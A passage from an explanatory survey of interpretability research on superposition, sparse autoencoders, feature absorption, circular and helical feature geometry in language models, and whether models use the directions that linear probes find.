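LLaMA-2-7B's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another. Ordinary text involves far more concepts than that, counting every person, place and technical term. If each concept has its own direction, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one will pick up traces of others. Superposition means storing more concepts than dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. It can work because any one piece of text involves only a small fraction of all concepts.

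### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in 2022 with a very small network. Its input is a list x of made-up feature strengths. Each feature is absent (0) with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to features the researchers chose as important.

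With 20 features and five dimensions, the solution depended on how rarely the features were present (their sparsity). When every feature was always present, the network represented the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the other 15. As the features became rarer, it represented additional ones in overlapping directions. Without the ReLU, it represented only five features, however rare they were.

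*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through the smallest case, in which two features that are either 0 or 1 share a single dimension. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂ and recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both outputs are 0. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, both are present 0.01% of the time, and the expected squared error is 0.0002. The error would be 0.01 for a network that stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever each feature is present less than half the time.

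Without the ReLU, the best linear reading of h accounts for only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are, because when one feature is active it makes the reading for the other negative.

### Pairs, triangles and tetrahedra

Elhage and colleagues next gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much of a dimension each feature had to itself, they divided the squared length of its vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors onto its direction. For two opposite unit vectors, this gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, whose dot products are −1/2, it gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular arrangement of vectors, rather than varying smoothly.

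| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Different shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape. In a triangle, a single feature of strength 1 gives readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU removes the two errors. If all three features are equally strong, their vectors add up to zero, which is also the activation vector when no features are present, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

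These polytopes differ from the convex hulls of category members in the earlier sections. The corners of a category's hull are alternatives within one concept, such as mammal, bird and fish, whereas the four features at the corners of a toy-model tetrahedron need not be related and form that shape only because it packs them efficiently.

The geometry also differs, because sibling categories in Gemma have similar vectors, whereas the features in a toy triangle point away from each other. In the six-word example, the vectors for "dog", "cat" and "horse" span three dimensions, and their tips form a triangle centred on the vector for "mammal". Subtracting that centre leaves three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane, as in the toy model. The toy network needs one fewer dimension because it lacks the component that would represent the general concept.

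Elhage and colleagues suspected that such regular shapes were "too elegant to be true" of real networks and resulted at least partly from their set-up. Most of their features occurred independently, unlike concepts in text. When they made some features occur together, the network gave those features perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room it placed them close together, and with even less it merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other.

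*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) repeated the exercise with realistic correlations, including some from internet text. Overlap between features that often occur together can help, because the presence of one is evidence for the other and their contributions reinforce each other. The features formed cycles and clusters of related features, which resemble what researchers find in language models more than isolated tetrahedra do. These arrangements were most common when dimensions were scarce and when training penalised large weights. The paper does not fully explain mathematically when this reinforcement outweighs the ReLU's filtering of noise.

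### The noise from fifty other features

Suppose that 50 features are active in a 4,096-dimensional activation vector, each with strength 1 and a random direction of length one. A linear probe reads along the direction of one further feature. Each active feature adds its dot product with that direction to the reading, and for random directions this is typically about 1/√4096, positive or negative. Independent errors add by their squares, so the total noise is about

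√(50/4096) ≈ 0.11.

A feature of strength 1 is nine times as large as this noise and easy to detect. A feature of strength 0.3 is only 2.7 times as large. If the noise follows a bell curve, the AUROC for the weaker feature is still high, at about 0.97, but a monitor for it can work poorly if the concept is rare. Suppose the concept occurs in one token in 10,000, or 100 in a million. With the alarm threshold at 0.15, a monitor reading a million tokens would catch about 91 of the 100 and raise about 87,000 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.44 would cut the false alarms to about 30, but the monitor would then catch only about 10 of the 100.

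Averaging the readings over a long passage would reduce the noise, but the benefit is limited because neighbouring tokens share many of their active features. An attacker can also exploit the overlaps. In the toy model, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed.

Assuming that concept directions are random can understate how much they overlap. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as ugly to beautiful and hard to soft, in the middle layers of two Llama models. If the directions were perpendicular, any three components would account for about 9% of their variance. The top three accounted for more than 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The overlaps also matched how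 survey respondents associated these qualities.

When the researchers steered the model by moving its representation of a word towards a concept, related concepts were affected too. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it "soft". Across pairs of directions, the size of this side effect correlated with their cosine similarity. The side effects were much smaller in the larger model, but so were the intended effects.

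One closely related concept can therefore affect a probe's reading more than many unrelated ones. A fully active concept with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the probe's direction adds 0.3 to the reading, nearly three times the typical noise from all 50 random features. It adds the same amount whenever it is fully active, so averaging over more text would not help.

### How many features fit?

A probe can avoid some of this interference by reading along a direction other than the feature's own, as in the earlier example of truth and topic. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, to limit interference, each probe must be nearly perpendicular to the *other features'* vectors. With more features than dimensions, no set of probes can avoid interference entirely.

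Garg and colleagues then ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. They require every reading to be within a fixed error of the true value for every possible combination of active features. If any decoding method is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, by a classical result from compressed sensing. With linear probes, about k² log m are enough, and they prove that the number cannot be much lower. Giving each probe an offset and a ReLU does not help much.

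The k² comes from guarding against the worst case. If up to k features can all shift a reading the same way, the cosines between directions must be below error/k to keep the total within the permitted error. Random directions achieve this when d is roughly 4 ln(m) · (k/error)². For a million features and an error of 0.5, this gives about 3,500 dimensions if four features are active at once, which would fit in LLaMA-2-7B, and about 550,000 if 50 are active. The earlier figure of 0.11 for 50 features is a typical error, and some combinations produce far larger ones.

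The required number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, m, so squaring m from a million to a trillion only doubles it. On this account, the number of concepts active at once limits a linear monitor much more than the total number the model has stored.

The number of features a model needs depends on what counts as a feature. In one experiment, Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Giving each combination of word and grammatical role its own feature would take 159 features, whereas their method builds the combinations from 82 word vectors and three role vectors. The method accounted for over 90% of the variance in the activations of three text-embedding models and over 60% in three language models. The reduction is modest here but would grow quickly with more roles.

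### Recovering the list with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover a model's feature directions without labels. It is a second, simpler network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, the dictionary:

h ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …, with z = ReLU(Vh + c).

The entries of z are the latents, and most of them should be zero for any given text. Training therefore rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises the sum of the latents or keeps only the k largest. Researchers work out what a latent represents by looking at the texts that activate it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes how Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 33.5 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Some latents appeared to respond to deception, power-seeking and flaws in code.

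Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions. The survey reports a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common designs accounted for 67% of the variance but found only three of the directions, while another design found nearly all of them. When some features were much more frequent than others, the two common designs found 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all for the most frequent features.

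### How "dog" can absorb "animal"

Hierarchies cause a more specific problem. Suppose that "animal" has the direction w₁ and that whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals has a perpendicular direction w₂, both of length one. A text about a dog gives the activation vector w₁ + w₂, and a text about any other animal gives w₁. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both exactly:

| Dictionary | Active latents for a dog | Sum of latents |
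|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | "animal" and "dog" | 2 |
| w₁ and w₁ + w₂ | "dog" only | 1 |

The sparsity penalty favors the second dictionary. Its "animal" latent does not activate on any text about a dog, because the "dog" latent has absorbed the general concept. The survey takes this argument from Chanin and colleagues, who found the effect in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and a latent specific to that word carried the information instead. Switching off the "short" latent lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the incorrect letters, by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size, though the researchers measured them only for first letters.

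Absorption produces overlapping dictionary entries even when the underlying features are perpendicular, as w₁ and w₂ are. In Park and colleagues' theory, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain the vector for "animal". A dictionary can store the "animal" vector once and add separate entries for what "mammal" and "bird" each add to it, or it can repeat the "animal" vector in the entries for both. Repeating it requires fewer active latents.

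It is debatable whether this is an error, because the absorbed entry w₁ + w₂ is what Park and colleagues would call the vector for "dog". But it is a serious problem for a monitor, because a latent that seems to represent deception in every example a researcher checks might not activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent.

### Nested, greedy and larger dictionaries

One remedy is a nested, or Matryoshka, dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the activations with its first group of latents alone, then with a larger group that includes the first, and so on. Because the first group has to work without a "dog" latent that comes later, its "animal" latent has to respond to dogs. In SAEBench, a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries, increasing the size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every design except the nested one. The nested design also scored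 best on five of eight measures at the larger size.

A nested dictionary did worse on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, which had no hierarchy. It found only 0.03% of the directions when all features were equally frequent. The survey also points out that nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one in the dictionary does not show that the model uses it.

Matching pursuit instead changes how the autoencoder chooses latents. It picks the direction that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what remains. This should suit a hierarchy with perpendicular steps, because subtracting "animal" leaves the part that distinguishes a dog. But on artificial data with 16,384 hierarchical and correlated features, matching pursuit identified the features poorly even though it reconstructed the activations well. It had used accidental overlaps between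 the features' true directions to improve the reconstruction.

A newer answer is that the dictionaries were too small and their sparsity limits too strict. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activations are sparse sums of feature directions, larger dictionaries should recover more and more of those features, starting with the most frequent. General features that disappear as a dictionary grows should eventually return.

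They tested this on two text-embedding models, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal components.

The predicted return also occurred. In a 512-latent dictionary, a latent for words starting with "a" responded to 96% of the words starting with "ab". In a 2,048-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent responded to only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" latent responded instead. Recovery of the general feature improved again in the largest dictionaries. The dip in recovery disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per text as the largest, so they suspect that strict sparsity limits are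 the main cause.

Their proof avoids the problem in the "dog" example, where both strengths were always 1, by assuming that a specific feature can be stronger than the general one. If "animal" has strength 1 and "dog" has strength 2, a dictionary with the entry w₁ + w₂ would need an "animal" latent of −1 to reconstruct the activation, which the ReLU rules out. How often language models meet this assumption is unknown, and Peng and colleagues did not test the layers of a text-generating model. Their theory also implies that rare concepts are the last to get a latent, and these may include the ones most important for safety monitoring.

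### Autoencoder features against plain probes

When the concept to detect is already known, the practical alternative is to train a probe directly on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared direct probes with autoencoder probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The direct probes used logistic regression and four other standard methods on the original activations of Gemma-2-9B.

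The researchers asked whether adding autoencoder probes would help a practitioner who uses validation data to pick the best method for each task. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on new data would be slightly lower than without them. The researchers had expected latents to help more in difficult conditions, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns. But adding autoencoder probes brought no average gain with as few as two training examples, with classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, or with up to half the labels wrong. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text translated into another language, logistic regression generalised better overall than autoencoder probes.

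The survey also reports that on 500 concepts in two Gemma models, difference-of-means directions and linear probes detected concepts better than autoencoder latents did. Another comparison used models trained on chess games, where the true state of the board is known. On a measure of how well single latents identify properties of the board, the best dictionaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. Dictionaries from an untrained network scored 0.11, so the latents captured some real information, but far less than was available.

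Peng and colleagues' results count against the complaint that latents are unstable, but they don't change the finding that probes detect named concepts better. The remaining argument for autoencoders is that their dictionaries can suggest candidate concepts nobody was looking for. A probe can't do this because it needs labelled examples of a concept somebody has already thought of. Comparisons on named concepts don't measure this benefit.

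## Which concepts need more than one direction?

The days of the week need more than one direction because they repeat in a cycle. On a single line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be farthest apart even though they are adjacent in the cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models place the seven days in order on one circle and the twelve months on another. Later studies found that models represent numbers on a helix and the length of a line of text on a twisting curve.

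### When is a plane more than two features?

A circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions. Engels and colleagues define when a feature like this can be counted as two ordinary features. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that either are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), or form a mixture of cases that never occur together, with b always zero in one of them. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, while dog breeds with one direction each would form a mixture. If no rotation and shift works, the feature is irreducible.

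A circle is irreducible because it meets two conditions. Its points satisfy x² + y² = 1 whichever perpendicular axes we choose, so each coordinate restricts the other. A straight line also meets a circle in at most two points, so no line can contain a large share of the cases. Real activations are messier, so the researchers scored how closely each candidate met both conditions.

To find concepts that might need more than one direction, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity and examined the activations that each group could reconstruct. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers could interpret few of the others, and they did not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

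The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, while Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would get by guessing.

For the intervention, they fitted a probe that maps the activation vector at the day's name to a point on a circle,

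(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), where k is the number of the day.

The researchers moved this point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation vector from a question about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the point's angle determined the answer.

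### What a linear probe reads from a circle

Suppose the days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Within that plane, a linear probe's score depends only on how far a day extends along the probe's direction:

| Probe direction | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards Monday | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Turned 13° towards Tuesday | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

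With the first direction, a threshold of 0 separates Sunday, Monday and Tuesday from the other four days, and a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other six. A linear probe can separate any run of consecutive days from the rest. It cannot separate Monday and Thursday from the rest, because the line from Monday to Thursday crosses the line from Tuesday to Friday, so no straight boundary can put the two pairs on opposite sides.

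The first direction also gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score. The second gives every day a different score, but it puts them in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. The closest scores differ by 0.19, while neighbouring days are 0.87 apart on the circle, so a little noise would make the days hard to tell apart. A regression that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 reaches an R² of at most 0.66, even without noise. Two weighted sums, one for each coordinate, together identify the day perfectly.

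### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a size, but they also have a last digit, which repeats every ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both kinds of structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation vector for a number a as a fixed matrix C times this list:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

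A circle combined with a straight axis makes a helix, and here four circles share one axis. Some properties of a number still have a single direction. With a period of T = 2, the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so a linear probe can read off whether a number is even. The last digit needs both directions of the plane for T = 10.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. With a period of T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 27 is at 252 degrees and 15 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 27 + 15 = 42. Because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, this calculation requires multiplying coordinates, which a weighted sum can't do. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The non-linear parts of layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for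 the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one problem, replaced the activation vector for the first number with the vector for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. They then repeated the test with two approximations of the replacement vector, one from the helix and one from the nine strongest principal components.

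| Problem | Whole vector | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

The helix did better than the principal components on addition and subtraction but worse on multiplication and division, so the representation of numbers probably has further structure. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect on addition, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just anything.

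Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to work out which day is three days after Friday, instead of moving around the weekday circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it likewise adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from moving part of the activation vector between prompts at layer 18. When the researchers moved it from a question about months into a plain sum, the model output the number they predicted, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. It never output a month. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Switching these off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons work with circles of period 2,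 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, not 7 or 12.

Engels and colleagues intervened at the day's name, and their result still shows that the model uses the circle there to identify which day the question is about. But at least in Llama 3.1 8B, the model does not reach the answer by rotating along that circle. At the last token, a circle for the answer appears only around layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition.

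### Counting the characters in a line

A circle suits a quantity that repeats, but models can also represent quantities that only increase as curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives only tokens.

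A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the model's representations of it don't lie on a straight line. One probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activation vectors for the counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Removing this six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the one for another count, within the subspace, changed whether the model broke the line.

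Gurnee and colleagues argue that 150 values on a single axis would have to be either very close together or spread over a huge range. With extra dimensions, the values can lie on a curve that keeps neighbouring values apart while all the vectors have similar lengths.

The character count also needs more than one dimension because the model must compare it with the line width, and attention heads compare vectors by dot product. If count and width were single numbers on one axis each, the dot product would multiply them. The result would be 2,000 both for a line with 40 of 50 characters, which is nearly full, and for a line with 25 of 80, which is not. With two or more dimensions, a head can rotate the curve for the count until it lines up with the curve for the width, so that the dot product is largest when the count is a certain number of characters below the width. Several heads in the model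 do this with different offsets, since the output of one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

The final decision about whether to break the line is close to linear. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. So a curved representation in one layer can produce a linear one in a later layer.

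### What distance along a curve means

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose a general theory of such curves. A manifold is a shape that looks flat close up, such as a curve or a surface. In their version of the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector is

h = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + … ,

where ρᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is a vector of length one in a small subspace that belongs to that feature. In the ordinary hypothesis vᵢ never changes. Here it can turn within its subspace, and where it points gives the feature's value, such as the particular day or color.

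Let d be the distance in meaning between two values, for instance the number of days between two dates. Modell and colleagues assume that each value has its own vector and that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity is a smooth decreasing function g of d². For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 when d = 0 and about 1 + g′(0)d² when d is small, so

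distance between the vectors ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d.

Adding up many small steps gives the paper's main theorem, that the length of a path along the curve is proportional to the distance in meaning. The straight-line distance between far-apart points may not be proportional to it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the similarity between the representations of two counts falls below zero as the difference between the counts grows, then becomes positive again.

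For calendar dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance around the year. For colors, the fit to the color wheel was weaker. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, equal spacing did not fit, but spacing the years by the logarithm of 2019 minus the year gave a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, 1989 is 4.6 times as far from 1999 as 1900 is from 1910. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so the scale is plausible, but the researchers chose it after the simpler one had failed. They also had to propose each distance by hand, which would be hard for something like emotions.

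The theory also explains how a bend can help a linear probe. If a model stores the year z on a straight axis, a single threshold can separate earlier years from later ones but cannot isolate the 1940s. If the model instead stores the year on a curve that also has a component for z², a linear probe can compute 25 − (z − 1945)², which is positive only between 1940 and 1950.

A circle in a model's representations may come from the training text, even if the model never uses the circle. Nava and Wyart derive hierarchies from co-occurrence and cite related work that derives circles and maps in the same way. Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and falls smoothly with that distance. Apart from a constant pattern, the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table are then a sine and a cosine with equal eigenvalues, which together trace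 a circle.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the circle of weekdays were a continuous scale, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time between them, perhaps late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" was. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the weekdays behave like seven separate states.

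They reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for explicit clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the vectors about as much. Steering halfway towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours, so the time of day is mostly stored outside the plane.

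Sentences that are uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", do not fill the gaps between days either, because their points moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. When the researchers steered around the circle in equal steps from layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Earlier work found smooth changes, but it steered at layer 28, close to the output.

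In ordinary web text, the surrounding words shift the points for all seven days together. Within the plane, the points for each weekday had a scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the scatter therefore came from the surrounding text, and it would often cause a probe with a fixed threshold to identify the wrong day. Even the remaining scatter, about 0.16 along any one direction, is close to 0.19, the smallest gap between two days' scores on the ideal circle.

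Days are separate items, so these results may not carry over to colors or character counts.

### Regions instead of directions

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) makes the more radical proposal that the basic units of a network are regions of activation space in which the network acts linearly, rather than directions.

A ReLU neuron is either on, and outputs its weighted sum, or off, and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches, each output of the network is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proved that the inputs with the same on-off pattern form a convex polytope. These polytopes are unrelated to the hulls of category members, because their walls are where neurons switch.

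Crossing a wall can change what a direction does. Suppose x is the strength of a feature and later neurons compute

output = ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 2).

At x = 1 the output is 1, and at x = 2 it is 2. Above 2 the second neuron switches on, and at x = 4 the output is −2. The direction has stayed the same, but strengthening the feature now lowers the output. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations in one layer of an image classifier, it labelled a picture of a cougar as a cheetah. In their view, a direction has a reliable meaning only within some range, and the polytopes could show where that range ends. They reported that regions could have a single meaning where directions had several, and that walls were denser between inputs with different meanings.

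The polytope approach did not replace directions. One obstacle is the number of regions, since N neurons allow up to 2ᴺ on-off patterns. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, notes that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. Many language models also use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their regions have no sharp boundaries, although Black and colleagues suggest a version with softer ones.

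Researchers still study regions, but coarser ones. They look for stable regions, within which small changes to the activation vector have little effect on the output, regardless of which neurons switch on or off. Gupta and colleagues tested the days of the week this way and found seven stable regions, one around each day, extending inwards and outwards from the circle like spokes. They caution that nobody fully understands what causes stable regions, and that the model's scores for the names of the days account for part of the pattern.

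### When size carries the information

Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store it in a single state vector, provide the strongest counterexample to the linear picture. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. The smallest networks gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and marked its position by the vector's magnitude. The researchers call this an onion representation.

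In an invented example, symbol A is (1, 0), symbol B is (0, 1), and the network multiplies the first symbol in a sequence by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then adds up to (1.01, 0.1). To decode it, the network finds the symbol with the largest component, A, outputs it and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0.01, 0.1), where B has the largest component, so the network outputs B next.

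No linear probe can detect whether the second symbol is A. The first coordinate is 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11 when it is, and 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01 when it isn't. These two sets interleave, so no threshold on the first coordinate separates them. The second coordinate is always 1.11 minus the first, so it adds no information.

Csordás and colleagues used three methods to try to change one or more symbols in the stored sequence, each assuming that the network stores the sequence in a different way. The table shows how often the network then repeated the changed sequence correctly.

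| Assumed storage | 64 dimensions | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| Position marked by size | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

Giving each of the 30 symbols a separate direction for each of the nine positions would take hundreds of directions, which would be hard to keep apart in 64 dimensions. The onion representation needs only 30. Larger networks had room for separate subspaces. In the 64-dimensional networks, even a non-linear probe could not read all the positions at once, and only decoders that removed one symbol at a time succeeded.

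The onion suits a task in which the network needs the symbols in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not look for it in language models, but they suspect it could occur there because language models also have to fit many features into limited space.

### Small subspaces instead of lines

The linear representation hypothesis combines two claims. One is that each feature has a single direction, and the circle and the helix show that this is not true of every feature. The other is that an activation vector is a sum of contributions from separate features, and none of the evidence from language models here contradicts it. Engels and colleagues themselves describe the weekday feature as linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace. The onion is also a sum, but its positions share one subspace, so it contradicts the idea that each feature has its own subspace.

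Replacing lines with small subspaces is therefore a reasonable extension, but the claim that a concept has a subspace can easily be trivial. Any seven vectors fit in a flat space of six dimensions, so finding a subspace for the weekdays is not informative by itself. The claim is informative when the subspace has far fewer dimensions than the concept has values, as with two dimensions for seven days or six for 150 character counts. It is more informative when the shape also predicts data that weren't used to fit it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers they had left out when fitting the helix still lay at the expected positions on it.

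A probe can read a concept arranged in a circle as easily as one arranged along a line, provided the researcher knows to look for a circle. It needs a few weighted sums of the model's activations instead of one. But nobody knows in advance what shape a concept such as deception has, and even truth may need several directions.

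## Does the model use the directions that probes find?

A probe can read a concept accurately even if the model never uses it. In the toy model with an extra entry for newspaper text, a probe identified newspapers without error from that entry, though it affected no prediction. In a real model, a probe might read a by-product that no later layer depends on. It might also read a correlated concept, such as how likely a statement is instead of whether it is true. Or the probe may have learned the labels itself, using the activations only to recognise the training examples.

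### Training a probe on random labels

Control tasks test how much a probe can memorise. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer represents which words are nouns. For the control, the researcher flips a coin once for each word in the vocabulary, so "dog" might be labelled heads in every sentence and "run" tails. These labels are random, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by memorising each word's label. If the probe scores 95% on nouns and 90% on coin flips, its success on nouns is little evidence about the layer, because it could have memorised the nouns too. If it scores only 55% on coin flips, memorisation can't explain much of that success.

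Even linear probes can memorise a lot. With d weights and an offset, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on d + 1 examples, or 4,097 in LLaMA-2-7B, unless the examples happen to line up. Testing on new examples exposes most memorisation, but not when the test set repeats words from the training set. More flexible probes can memorise more. Lee and colleagues mention an early study of sentence structure that used a linear probe so that the probe would not learn to parse sentences itself.

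Passing a control task rules out only memorisation. The newspaper probe would pass because the extra entry contains no information about coin flips, but the model does not use that entry.

### Removing a direction

To find out whether a model needs a direction, researchers can erase it and check what changes. If v has length one, then

h′ = h − (h · v) v

has no component along v. Tigges and colleagues did this to the sentiment direction, and the resulting drop in accuracy on film reviews is good evidence that the model uses it.

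Erasing a probe's direction does not always erase the concept, however. In the earlier invented example, truth shifts the activation vector by (2, 0), topic shifts it by (z, z), and the best probe has weights (1, −1). True statements are at (2 + z, z) and false ones at (z, z). Erasing the direction (1, −1) moves the true statements to (1 + z, 1 + z) and leaves the false ones at (z, z), so truth still shifts the vector, but now in the same direction as topic.

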